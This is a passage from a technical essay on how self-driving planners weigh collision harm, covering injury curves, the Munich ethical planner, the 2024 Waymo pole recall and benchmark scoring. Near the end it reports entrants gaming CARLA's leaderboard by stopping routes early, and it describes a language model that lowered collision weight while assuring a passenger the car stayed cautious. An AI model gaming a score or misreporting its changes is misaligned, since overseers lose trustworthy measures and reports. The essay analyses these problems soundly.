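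The formula doesn't cover children. Monfort and Mueller excluded them because injury depends on the height of the vehicle's front relative to the person, and an ordinary car's bonnet may hit a small child where a pickup's would hit an adult. Extending the adult curve to children would probably understate the danger. Cyclists also need their own curve, although Geisslinger and colleagues group them with pedestrians. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits separate curves for cyclists and car occupants to data from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS). Because the data compare severe injuries with slight ones, the curves give the chance that an injury is severe, not the chance that a collision causes a severe injury. One zone of the car also had too few side-impact cases for its own curve.

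### Why crash samples overstate the danger

All of these curves depend on which crashes get into a database. Suppose that cars hit 100 pedestrians at a certain speed and seriously injure 10 of them. Investigators hear about all 10 serious cases but only 30 of the other 90, since people who get up and walk away often don't call the police. In the database, 10 of 40 pedestrians have serious injuries, so the risk appears to be 25% when it is actually 10%.

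Giving each under-sampled case more weight corrects this bias. In the example, each of the 30 milder cases would count three times. Monfort and Mueller weighted their sample using national crash figures, so that 54 crashes with injuries of grade 4 or 5 count as about 5, and 39 with minor injuries count as 94. The same bias affects data on collisions between cars. When *Profiting from correlations* (2016) corrected GIDAS data using other accident records, the estimated share of crashes with a delta-v above 70 km/h fell by about a quarter.

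Weighting doesn't remove all of the bias, because the national figures that Monfort and Mueller used for non-fatal injuries come from police reports, which also leave out minor collisions that nobody reported. The remaining error is probably largest at low speeds, where a cautious automated car would have most of its collisions.

Earlier US estimates were higher. A 2013 analysis by Tefft, using crashes from 1994 to 1998, put a 10% chance of death at 39 km/h, while the new data put it at 50 km/h. The two are closer at higher speeds, with a 50% chance of death at 65 and 68 km/h. Sampling may explain part of the difference, but vehicles and emergency medicine also changed over those two decades, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. An older German curve, based on 2,127 pedestrians in accidents between 1999 and 2007, is closer to the new US one. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with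 Reinforcement Learning and Vision* gives it as 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)), with v in km/h, which is an 8% chance of death at 50 km/h.

Recent German data still show less injury at a given speed than US data. The two countries' curves are nearly the same when Monfort and Mueller consider only vehicles of ordinary car height, which suggests that tall American vehicles account for most of the gap. A developer moving a planner from Munich to Phoenix should therefore consider vehicle shape before attributing a difference in injury risk to the country.

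The choice of injury threshold also changes what a curve measures. Geisslinger and colleagues chose MAIS3+ partly to avoid deciding whether death is worse than a life-long disability, so a broken thigh and a death both count as 1. For an average adult hit by an ordinary car, going from 36 to 56 km/h multiplies the chance of serious injury by 2.5 but the chance of death by about 10. A planner that only counts serious injuries will therefore calculate a much smaller benefit from slowing down from 56 km/h than one that gives deaths extra weight.

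Comparing the curves gives a rough harm weight based on injury alone. At 36 km/h, with one person in each vehicle, hitting the pedestrian causes about 5 times as much expected serious injury as running into the back of the stationary car. Subtracting each curve's value at zero speed raises the ratio to about 7. The ratio of 30 used earlier to explain equal worth was only an illustration, and the real ratio will vary with speed, vehicle and the number of people on board.

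### Energy as a measure of severity

Some planners estimate severity from kinetic energy, without an injury curve. In the worked example for their January 2026 risk method, Tolksdorf and colleagues multiply a factor based on the two masses, m_e m_o / 2(m_e + m_o), by a speed term and a weight for the parts of the vehicles that touch. The speed term is v_e² + v_o² for a head-on collision and v_e² − v_o² when the automated car runs into the back of another. They set the weights by hand, at 20 when the front of one vehicle hits the middle of another, 5 when two fronts collide, and 1 for everything else.

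With three circles representing each vehicle, the method takes 0.43 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 0.42 for the probability of collision alone, so computing time is no reason to treat all collisions as equally severe. The method also accounts for the point of impact in more detail than the formula by Geisslinger and colleagues. In the tests, the estimated risk was higher when a car was struck on the driver's door than near the front, and much higher than when it was struck near the back, as the weights were designed to ensure.

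The speed term is harder to defend. In one pair of tests, the automated car travels at 15 m/s and the other car at 5 m/s, first towards it and then in the same direction. The speed terms are 250 and 200. But the energy that crushes the vehicles depends on the square of the closing speed, which is 20 m/s in the first case and 10 m/s in the second, so the terms should be 400 and 100. The hand-set weights of 5 and 1 widen the gap between the two cases, but they then correct for the error in the speed term as well as representing injury.

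The formula has a more serious problem with pedestrians. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested it only on pairs of 1,000 kg vehicles. With every weight set to 1, the car from the earlier example scores about 3,600 joules for hitting the pedestrian at 10 m/s, 42,000 for the stationary car and 95,000 for the pole, which makes the pole 26 times worse than the pedestrian. But most of that energy goes into bending metal, and it takes far less to injure a person. The pedestrian would need a weight of about 12 just to score as high as the stationary car, and the energy calculation provides no way to derive that weight.

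This is a flaw in the example more than in the method, which accepts any severity function. Tolksdorf and colleagues suggest more accurate ones, and an engineer could use Monfort and Mueller's curve for pedestrians and an occupant curve for cars. Without that change, energy mostly measures danger to the vehicle. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses energy for that purpose. Its collision cost combines a fixed amount for hitting anything with the obstacle's kinetic energy and a term for its relative speed. That suits a model of how drivers perceive danger to themselves, but a planner using it would treat hitting a slow, light person as one of the least serious collisions on the road.

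### Debris and animals

An object with nobody inside it can cause both direct and indirect harm. Direct harm is what the impact does to people in the car. Indirect harm comes from what follows, such as a swerve into another lane, a rear-end crash behind a braking car, or an object thrown at somebody. Injury curves describe only direct harm, which is the smaller of the two for a light object.

After the correction for zero delta-v, driving into the 10 kg crate at 10 m/s carries about a 0.01% chance of serious injury to one occupant. If the car instead swerves and hits an oncoming 1,500 kg car, also travelling at 10 m/s, the same curve gives about 0.11 expected serious injuries, assuming one person in each vehicle. Swerving is therefore worse than hitting the crate if the chance of that crash exceeds about one in a thousand. Hard braking is worse than hitting the crate if the chance of being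 struck by a following car closing at 8 m/s exceeds about one in 200.

A small error at the low end of an injury curve can send a car into oncoming traffic to avoid a crate. If the curve isn't corrected, hitting the crate appears to carry a 1.2% chance of injury, and a planner that compared only expected harm would accept almost a 9% chance of the head-on crash to avoid it.

These calculations leave out the crate's own movement. It leaves the bumper at almost the car's speed and may hit a pedestrian or a motorcyclist. Delta-v predicts that injury poorly because it describes the movement of the whole body. A 10 kg crate that strikes a standing adult at 10 m/s changes their velocity by only 1.2 m/s, but it could still badly injure them if it hit their head. Delta-v has the same limitation for debris that comes through a windscreen. The crate's mass is also unknown to the planner, since an empty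 cardboard box can look just like one full of tools.

Animals vary even more. A 75 kg deer produces the same delta-v as a 75 kg pedestrian, so the difference in harm comes entirely from whose injuries count. Hitting the deer at 10 m/s changes the car's velocity by 0.4 m/s. Hitting a 500 kg moose or horse would change it by 2.1 m/s, less than half the change from hitting the stationary car. That figure understates the danger to the car's occupants, because the animal's body stands above the bonnet and can come through the windscreen. A horse may also have a rider, who should be counted as an unprotected road user. A planner that assigns all animals the same low severity would underestimate the harm from hitting large ones, while one that swerves for every animal would repeat the mistake with the crate.

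### Poles and the 2024 Waymo recall

Unlike a crate, a fixed pole causes nearly all its harm directly, to the people in the car. It had the highest figure for occupants in the table, at 6.4%, though a pole that snaps or bends would stop the car less abruptly. But at 3 m/s, the corrected chance of serious injury is under 1%, and damage to the bodywork becomes the more likely result.

On 21 May 2024 a driverless Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. It had no passengers and nobody was hurt, but the car was damaged. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), which the company filed with the US road safety regulator on 10 June as recall 24E-049, covers 672 vehicles, all with its fifth-generation driving software. According to Waymo, a collision could occur if four conditions coincided:

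- The pole or pole-like permanent object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the object a "low damage score".
- The object was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The list implies that a low score could stop the car from avoiding an object that its sensors had detected. Such a filter can reduce false alarms, but it also turns the severity estimate into an early all-or-nothing decision. An underestimate in a cost function gives a collision too little weight, but if the software filters the object out, the planner may not count the collision at all, and other safeguards have to prevent it. In the alley, one of those safeguards was missing because the map lacked the road edge.

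Waymo's field safety committee began overseeing the analysis the day after the crash. Between 29 May and 3 June, the company installed new software in all affected vehicles to improve their response to poles and similar permanent objects. It also added hard road edges near such objects to its maps, and every affected vehicle was using the new map by 6 June. Waymo's safety board had decided on 5 June that the old combination of software and map warranted a recall report. Because Waymo owned all the cars, it had no customers to notify and had finished the repair before it filed the report.

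The two changes protect against different failures. A road edge on the map can keep the car away from a pole even if the perception system misjudges it, but only where the map is right. If a pole is new or the mapmakers missed it, the software has to deal with it.

Waymo did not explain how the damage score works. It entered "NR", for not reported, as the cause of the defect, and the filing gives no definition of the score, no scale and no threshold below which the car may ignore an object. The name could refer to damage to the car, damage to the object or injury to people, and each of these measures would rank a pole, a parked car and a pedestrian very differently. Waymo also did not disclose whether the score depends on speed, whether people and animals receive one, or why a wooden utility pole scored low. It is also unclear whether the new software gives poles a higher score or makes the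 car avoid them regardless of score.

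## Building the weights into the planner

Once the planner has an expected harm for each path, it must weigh that harm against delay, comfort and traffic rules. It can combine them all into one score, reject any path whose expected harm exceeds a limit, or rank the rules so that a lower rule matters only when paths tie on the higher ones.

### A crate, a following car and a cyclist

Suppose a crate lies in an automated car's lane, with another car following closely and a cyclist riding alongside. The automated car can drive over the crate, brake or swerve.

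| Action | Who could be hurt | Probability of collision | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive over the crate | The car's occupants | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Brake | People in both cars | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Swerve | The cyclist | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

A planner that only counts collisions will swerve, because swerving has a 1% chance of contact, while driving over the crate makes contact certain. A planner that minimises expected harm will drive over the crate, because the expected harm is a third of that from swerving. In the study by Krügel and Uhl, participants' choices also differed significantly from what collision avoidance alone would produce.

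The result depends on two estimates that could easily be wrong. Braking would be the better choice if the crate's contents were heavy enough to raise the severity above 0.004, or if the following car dropped back far enough to bring the chance of a rear-end collision below 10%.

### Adding up the costs

A weighted sum multiplies expected harm, delay and discomfort by separate weights and adds the results:

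Cost = w_harm × expected harm + w_delay × delay + w_comfort × discomfort

Replace the crate with a fallen refrigerator, so that driving into it has an expected harm of 0.05. Braking costs 3 seconds and swerving costs half a second. If the harm weight is 1,000 and each second counts as 1, the scores are:

Drive into it: 1,000 × 0.05 + 0 = 50
Brake: 1,000 × 0.004 + 3 = 7
Swerve: 1,000 × 0.006 + 0.5 = 6.5

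The car swerves towards the cyclist to save 2.5 seconds. It would brake only if the harm weight were above 1,250.

A weight of 1,000 makes one certain serious injury only as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay, or about 17 minutes. Reviewers should do this conversion for any weighted sum, because the raw weights are hard to interpret. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses nominal weights of 300 for straying from the reference path, 100 for the probability of collision and 0.1 for quick steering. These terms have different units, so the weights don't mean that staying on the path matters three times as much as avoiding a collision.

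A fixed weight can also lead to riskier choices as other penalties grow. Geisslinger showed this with a simulated car stuck behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. The further the car's speed fell below its target, the more risk the planner accepted to get past, and the car eventually overtook the scooter.

### Limiting expected harm

When Geisslinger gave the same planner a maximum acceptable risk of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter, even though nobody had written a rule about overtaking or following distance. The overtaking paths exceeded the limit, so the planner could no longer choose them to save time.

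In the refrigerator example, a limit of 0.005 would allow braking and exclude the swerve. A limit of 0.01 would allow both, and the planner would again choose the swerve based on the weighted sum. With a limit of 0.001, no path would qualify, so the designer would have to specify what the car does next. The obvious fallback is to pick the path with the least expected harm, ignoring time and comfort.

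Limits also treat nearly identical paths differently. A path with an expected harm of 0.0049 passes and one with 0.0051 fails, even though injury estimates are far too rough to distinguish them. A limit on each plan also doesn't limit the risk of a whole journey. An hour contains 1,800 two-second plans, so a car that reached a limit of 10⁻⁵ in every plan would be expected to cause 0.018 serious injuries an hour, or about one every 56 hours.

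### Ranking the rules

A strict ranking compares paths on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. Engineers call it lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. If preventing injury ranks first, property damage second and delay third, no reduction in delay or property damage can justify more expected injury. The car in the refrigerator example therefore brakes, without anyone having to decide how many seconds of delay an injury is worth. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a 2020 controller by Wang and colleagues that uses lexicographic optimisation.

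A rulebook is a more flexible version of this design. Each rule has a measure of how badly a path breaks it, and the designer can leave some rules unranked against each other. The designer then doesn't have to rank rules that nobody knows how to rank, but the planner needs another way to choose between two paths that each break a different one of those rules.

The wording of the top rule matters as much as its position. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* proposes that cars follow traffic law except when they must break it to avoid a collision. Read literally, this rule would let the car cross a solid line to avoid the crate, and a planner that put "avoid collisions" first would choose to swerve. Putting "minimise injury" first prevents that swerve. The order of the lower rules is also disputed. According to Stanford HAI, some people in the industry favour "naturalistic driving",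 in which the car speeds when human drivers do.

The main weakness of strict rankings is the one that the example of the scraped van illustrated: estimated harms are almost never exactly equal, so the top rule settles nearly every choice. Designers can treat small differences as ties, but this causes a problem of its own. Suppose the planner ignores differences in expected harm of up to 0.003 and then prefers the action least likely to damage property. In the crate example:

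- Braking beats driving over the crate, because their harms tie and braking is less likely to cause damage.
- Swerving beats braking for the same reason.
- Driving over the crate beats swerving, because their harms differ by 0.004.

Each action ranks below another, so the planner has no best choice. Comparing every path with the safest one fixes this. Driving over the crate and braking are both within 0.003 of the minimum, so the planner rules out the swerve and chooses to brake.

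Even with this repair, strict rankings work better for weighing people against property than for weighing people against each other. If harm to cyclists ranked above harm to occupants, the car would put its occupants in grave danger to make a cyclist very slightly safer.

### How the Munich planner chooses a path

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues developed at the Technical University of Munich combines all three designs. It generates a set of two-second paths by combining several sideways positions with several target speeds. A neural network predicts where each road user will be, in the form of a bell-shaped distribution around the likeliest position. From this, the planner calculates the probability of a collision at each moment and multiplies it by the estimated harm. The highest value along the path becomes that road user's risk, R. The planner then sorts the paths into four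 validity levels, from worst to best:

1. The vehicle physically cannot follow the path.
2. The planned path leads to a collision.
3. The path exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
4. The path is valid.

The planner always picks from the best level that contains at least one path. If that level is the fourth, it chooses the path with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and mobility. Otherwise, it chooses the path with the lowest risk cost alone.

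The levels form a short, strict ranking, which could lead to the wrong choice in the crate example. If the planner listed the crate as an obstacle, driving over it would fall into the second level. Braking and swerving would fall into the third or fourth, so the planner would choose one of them even though both cause more expected harm. Leaving light debris out of the collision check would solve this, but the software would then have to judge correctly which objects are harmless. That judgment can fail, as it did when Waymo's software gave a utility pole a low damage score.

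The risk cost has four terms. With n road users, where H is the estimated harm to a person if the collision happens, they are:

Total risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n
Equality: J_E = the average difference in risk between all pairs of road users
Worst case: J_M = (the largest H)^γ
Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The first term favours the path with the least expected harm overall. Geisslinger and colleagues added the equality term to stop the planner from lowering the total by putting one person at very high risk. The worst-case term, based on Rawls, depends only on how badly someone could be hurt, not on how likely that is. A cyclist with a severity of 0.6 adds the same amount whether the chance of a collision is one in a hundred or one in a million. Because risks are usually tiny, the exponent γ (at least 1) shrinks this term to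 keep it from overwhelming the others. The responsibility term reduces the weight given to people who create the danger.

Each of the first three terms can lead to a bad choice if used alone. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the equality term ranks certain, maximum harm to two people above a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because both people face the same risk in the first option.

Combining the terms doesn't always prevent this. Suppose one path exposes two people to risks of 0.2 and 0.1, and another exposes both to 0.2, with the same worst-case harm. With equal weights of 1, the total-risk and equality terms add up to 0.25 for the first path and 0.20 for the second, so the planner picks the second path, even though it is worse for one person and no better for the other. The equality weight is too high relative to the total-risk weight. If the total-risk weight is more than twice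 the equality weight, the planner picks the first path.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems for testing planners. Some scenarios are recordings of real traffic, and others are critical situations that the collection's creators designed by hand. The researchers compared the "ethical" planner, which weighted its principles equally, with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own vehicle's risk and a standard planner that did not account for risk.

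The team compared the 100 highest risk values for each planner, because nearly all the others were close to zero. Both risk-aware planners lowered the risk for everyone compared with the standard one. The ethical planner put its own vehicle at about the same risk as the selfish one did, but put other people at much lower risk, especially vulnerable road users. The simulated accidents supported this less clearly, because total harm to people outside the vehicle was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

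For the dissertation, Geisslinger replaced the equal weights with weights from an online survey. Each of the nine questions offered a choice between two ways of dividing probability and harm between two people. Averaging the answers of 247 participants gave weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst case. Most participants were men in their twenties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented. Participants also disagreed widely, and Geisslinger accepts that the average is a compromise that doesn't reflect a consensus among them.

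The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions in the 2,000 scenarios, which is roughly the expected number of serious injuries. The figures for people in other vehicles are Geisslinger's total for everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Own occupants | Vulnerable road users | People in other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ignores risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
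| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst case only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56% and increased harm to its own occupants by 6%. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice the 0.51 increase for the car's own occupants. Most of the added harm therefore fell on people who had not chosen to ride in the automated car, although Geisslinger describes the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated vehicle.

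Compared with minimising total risk alone, adding the equality and worst-case terms reduced harm to vulnerable road users by only 0.08 and increased total harm by 0.31. The worst-case term on its own did almost as badly as ignoring risk. An engineer could reasonably start with expected harm alone and add other terms only if tests show that they help.

These numbers are small. No person's harm can exceed 1, so the gap of 1.91 between the ethical and selfish planners for vulnerable road users could come from as few as two people. The simulated traffic also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the automated car, so other vehicles could hit it from behind when a real driver would have braked. Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the tests because, if nobody else can react, avoiding a collision is always up to the automated car.

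### Discounting the risk of people who break the rules

The factor r in the responsibility term ranges from 0 to just under 1. When r is 0.5, the total-risk term counts only half of a person's risk. The Munich planner would set r according to three considerations. The first is whether the person broke a traffic rule, which the software checks by calculating the area they could legally reach. They are responsible for any collision that would happen outside this area. The second is the danger that a vehicle brings to the road, so the planner always counts slightly less of the risk to drivers of motor vehicles because of their vehicles' mass. The third is who could have avoided the collision, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash.

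The case for the discount is that traffic works because people can rely on each other to follow the rules. If somebody runs a red light, it seems unfair to transfer part of the risk to a person who was riding correctly. Pedestrians who know that automated cars will stop may step out in front of them, and Geisslinger and colleagues also want to discourage this. They see the discount as a way to promote the culture of responsibility that the EU expert group called for.

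But the discount would also apply to a child who runs into the road after a ball, a mistake that children are known to make. Suppose, for illustration, that hard braking leaves the child with an expected harm of 0.030 and the driver behind with 0.010, while gentle braking leaves the child with 0.045 and the driver with none. Hard braking has the lower total, 0.040 against 0.045. Setting r to 0.5 for the child halves the weight of the child's harm, and the totals become 0.025 for hard braking and 0.0225 for gentle braking. The car therefore brakes gently, and the child's expected harm rises by half.

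Geisslinger and colleagues respond to a similar objection from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, who pointed out that judging responsibility can be endlessly complicated. They agree that a pedestrian who runs into the street out of carelessness differs from one who is running for their life. They reply that a car has limited information and that perfect solutions will probably never exist, but that this should not stop engineers from starting work on ethical software.

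This is a good reply to somebody who demands perfection, but it doesn't justify the discount. If the car can't tell carelessness from panic, it could give everybody the benefit of the doubt by setting r to zero. The car's limited view can also make innocent people look guilty. Geisslinger's example is a vehicle that moves unexpectedly because of another vehicle that the automated car can't see. A cyclist swerving around a pothole hidden from the car would have the same problem. Exempting children would require the car to estimate age, which German law prohibits the car from using when lives are at stake.

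The discount is also unlikely to deter anyone. A car with a clear road behind it would still stop for a pedestrian who stepped out on purpose, and small children cannot respond to an incentive they don't know about.

Geisslinger intended the discount only for conflicts between people's risks, but the formula applies it more widely. When the planner adds risk to comfort and mobility, the risk to a jaywalker with an r of 0.5 also counts half as much against the passengers' time. A designer who wants to keep the discount could avoid this by using the full risk whenever the alternative is only delay or discomfort.

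The discount also has to be limited, because too large a discount would give the car a better score for endangering the person responsible. Geisslinger's dissertation prevents this in the total-risk term by dividing the discount by n and keeping r below 1. The 2022 preprint states the same aim, but its printed formula leaves out the division. With two road users, each person's risk has a weight of one half in the average, so without the division an r of 0.6 would reduce the responsible person's weight to −0.1. The dissertation's later version of the formula is therefore the better one to reuse.

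### Counting risk from both sides of a collision

A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may know exactly where both vehicles are going, while the other driver has no idea that it is there. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that a planner should therefore estimate the risk from each road user's point of view. Their planner can minimise any of three risk costs, shown here without the discount for events further in the future:

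Egoistic: J_e = (w / N) × sum of the risks that others pose to the automated car
Altruistic: J_a = (w / N) × sum of the risks that the automated car poses to others
Collective: J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

N is the number of other road users. To calculate the altruistic cost, the car estimates how uncertain each of them is about its own next move.

Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios with merges, T-junctions and a highway. They repeated each scenario with low, moderate and high uncertainty among the other road users. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the automated car's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced that of every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest overall risk, because it put the automated car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

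The collective planner also adjusted to how predictable the car was to other drivers. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they had a good idea of what the car would do, and waited for a larger gap when they did not. A weight based only on object class cannot produce this useful behaviour.

The team criticises the Munich planner for ignoring differences between the two sides of a collision. The criticism is fair for uncertainty but not for severity, since the Munich harm formula gives the lighter party a larger delta-v and has a separate curve for unprotected people. The 2026 planner does less to distinguish the harm to each side, because it measures severity by kinetic energy, which is a poor guide to how badly a pedestrian would be hurt. The team also set the uncertainty levels by hand, and the simulated traffic again did not react. The results support counting both sides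 of a collision, but they don't show how many injuries this would prevent.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also mention that Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected that some of the Munich planner's principles were taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. Geisslinger regards such conflicts as the reason for combining several principles. But a weighted sum only settles a conflict by giving one side more weight, and someone still has to justify the weights.

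### Language models that change the weights

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues let passengers change the weights by talking to the car. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads a request such as "I'm feeling dizzy" and gives each of six cost terms a score from 1 to 10, which the software converts into weights. It then describes the change in plain language, and the passenger approves or corrects it before it takes effect.

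The planner's risk cost combines a weighted sum with something close to a limit:

C_risk = w_soft × P + w_hard × (1 if P is above 0.05, otherwise 0)

P is the probability of hitting any other road user. The language model can change the soft weight but not the hard one, which is very high. The formula doesn't include severity, so it penalises a collision with a cyclist as much as an equally likely collision with a lorry.

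A request can weaken the protection of other people without changing the collision score. In response to "I'm feeling dizzy", the model scored both speed tracking and collision risk at 5. In response to "We are very late, please be quick", it scored speed tracking at 9 and collision risk still at 5. Only the relative size of the weights affects the planner, so collision risk now counted 44% less relative to speed. The model also raised the target speed from 10 to 20 metres per second. In a similar exchange, it told the passenger that the car would "still be cautious about safety". The passenger sees these descriptions but not the weights, and other road users, such as a cyclist in the next lane, have no input.

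In these merging tests, surrounding traffic kept the car's average speed at about 3.5 metres per second however urgent the request. In another test, the researchers gave the model a description of a car that had already joined a main road, including the words "No immediate collision risk is present". Relative to speed, the resulting weights counted collision risk about a quarter as much as those from a cautious description of the same manoeuvre. When the car used the less cautious weights before it had finished merging, it hit a vehicle that did not give way. Switching between the two descriptions at the right moment avoided the crash.

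A stronger language model would probably interpret requests better, but a wrong description could still cause it to make mistakes. The hard penalty did not prevent the crash either. Once every available path exceeds 5%, the penalty adds the same amount to all of them and no longer affects which one the planner chooses. It would be safer to let passengers adjust comfort and target speed within legal limits, but keep the weight on harm to others fixed relative to speed.

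### When high weights stop the vehicle from moving

Raising the harm weight eventually makes a vehicle stop and stay there. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Geisslinger and colleagues cite it to explain why automated cars have to accept some risk of collision. Predictions become less certain the further ahead they extend, and a bell curve never reaches zero, so every path forward on a crowded street has some expected harm, while standing still appears to have none.

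Suppose people are waiting at a bus stop beside the lane (illustrative figures). Passing them at 30 km/h has an expected harm of 0.00001. Passing at 15 km/h has an expected harm of 0.000002 and takes 12 seconds longer. Waiting until everyone has left has no expected harm but takes 60 seconds longer. If each second of delay counts as 1, the harm weight determines what the car does:

| Harm weight | What the car does |
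|---|---|
| Below 1.5 million | Passes at 30 km/h |
| 1.5 million to 24 million | Slows to 15 km/h |
| Above 24 million | Waits |

If new passengers keep arriving, a car with a weight above 24 million never leaves. The other two designs can also leave the car stuck. A limit below 0.000002 rules out both ways of passing, and a strict ranking without a tolerance makes the car wait however small the risk of passing is, because waiting has zero risk.

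An engineer can find the freezing point by running the same set of scenarios repeatedly and changing only the harm weight, for example tripling it each time. For each value, the engineer records total expected harm, the share of trips completed, average speed and time spent stationary when the way was clear. As the weight increases, harm should at first fall quickly with little loss of speed. Near the freezing point, harm barely falls, while stationary time rises and more trips remain unfinished. Repeating the runs with smaller steps around this point shows how much margin the chosen weight has.

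Geisslinger ran a similar sweep on the maximum acceptable risk. Total harm fell from 15.21 without a limit to 14.13 at 10⁻³, 13.32 at 10⁻⁴ and 12.00 at 10⁻⁵, but rose to 12.73 at 10⁻⁶. Freezing did not cause the rise, since the average speed was slightly higher at the tightest limit than at the loosest. Geisslinger attributes the rise to slowing down or stopping, which can cause accidents when other traffic doesn't react. A sweep meant to find the limit at which the vehicle freezes therefore needs simulated road users who brake, wait and make room. The planner should also count the risk of being hit from behind while stationary, or stopping will look safer than it is.

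The Munich planner divides total risk by the number of road users, so the number of people in the scene also affects how much each person's risk counts. If one pedestrian faces a risk of 0.01 and one other person faces none, the average is 0.005. With 19 others who face none, it is 0.0005, so the same pedestrian's risk counts a tenth as much against delay. This makes the car less likely to freeze in crowds, but the car also accepts less delay to protect a person on a busy street than on a quiet one. The collective planner also divides by the number of road users. For either design, an engineer should run the sweep separately for quiet and crowded scenes, and check that a weight that keeps the car moving in a crowd still makes it slow down for the one person at risk.

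## Weights set by training objectives and benchmark scores

The weight a learned planner gives to harm comes from the score or examples its developers train it on, so nobody has to enter a number for harm, as an engineer writing a cost function does. In research, that score is often a public benchmark, whose designers had to give each kind of collision a value in order to rank competing systems.

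### How two benchmarks score a collision

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Software that enters the leaderboard drives a set of routes, and its score for each route is the percentage it completed multiplied by an infraction penalty. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the penalty starts at 1, and each collision multiplies it by 0.50 for a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle or 0.65 for a static object. Version 2.1, which replaced it in March 2025, adds up coefficients instead. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets them at 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.60 for a static object:

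Penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficients)

NAVSIM, another benchmark, uses recordings of real traffic. The software plans the next four seconds of a scene, and the simulator moves the car along that plan while everybody else repeats what they did in the recording. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the overall score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

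PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

EP is progress along the route, from 0 to 1. TTC is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision at its current speed and heading, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. NC is 1 if the car had no at-fault collisions, 0.5 if it had a single one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise.

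The table shows the factor by which collisions alone multiply each score.

| At-fault collisions | CARLA 2.0 | CARLA 2.1 | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One vehicle | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0 |
| One static object | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Two pedestrians | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Five static objects | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0 |

Under either version of CARLA's formula, software that hits two pedestrians ranks above software that hits five static objects, if both finish the route. The coefficients for a pedestrian and a vehicle differ by a factor of only 1.4, but on the injury curves used earlier, hitting a pedestrian at 36 km/h was about 5 times as bad as running into the back of a stationary car. CARLA's coefficients don't depend on speed, so touching a pole while parking lowers the score as much as hitting it at 50 km/h.

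CARLA 2.1 also penalizes delay. Some scenarios can block the car indefinitely, and failing to get past one within four minutes has a coefficient of 0.4. Three of these time-outs reduce the penalty factor to 0.45, lower than the 0.5 for hitting one pedestrian. The effect of hitting a pedestrian also depends on earlier infractions. It halves the score on an otherwise clean route, but after four collisions with static objects it lowers the factor only from 0.29 to 0.23.

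NAVSIM puts vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles in a single group, which Dauner and colleagues call "vulnerable agents". A plan that hits a child therefore gets the same score as one that hits two cones or a parked car. The score doesn't drop if a pedestrian walks into the side of the car while the car is in its own lane and away from an intersection, because the rules don't count that collision as the car's fault.

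CARLA said it changed its formula because entrants had found they could score higher by ending a route early, since each further infraction cut the remaining score by a percentage. The change had nothing to do with injury. For example, software that hit one vehicle in every tenth of a route would score 7.2 under version 2.0 if it stopped after 20% of the route and 0.6 if it finished. Under version 2.1 it would score 8.3 if it stopped there and 12.5 if it finished, so finishing would give the higher score. The problem affected weak systems, and according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), no entrant had scored above 6.8 out of 100 on version 2.0.

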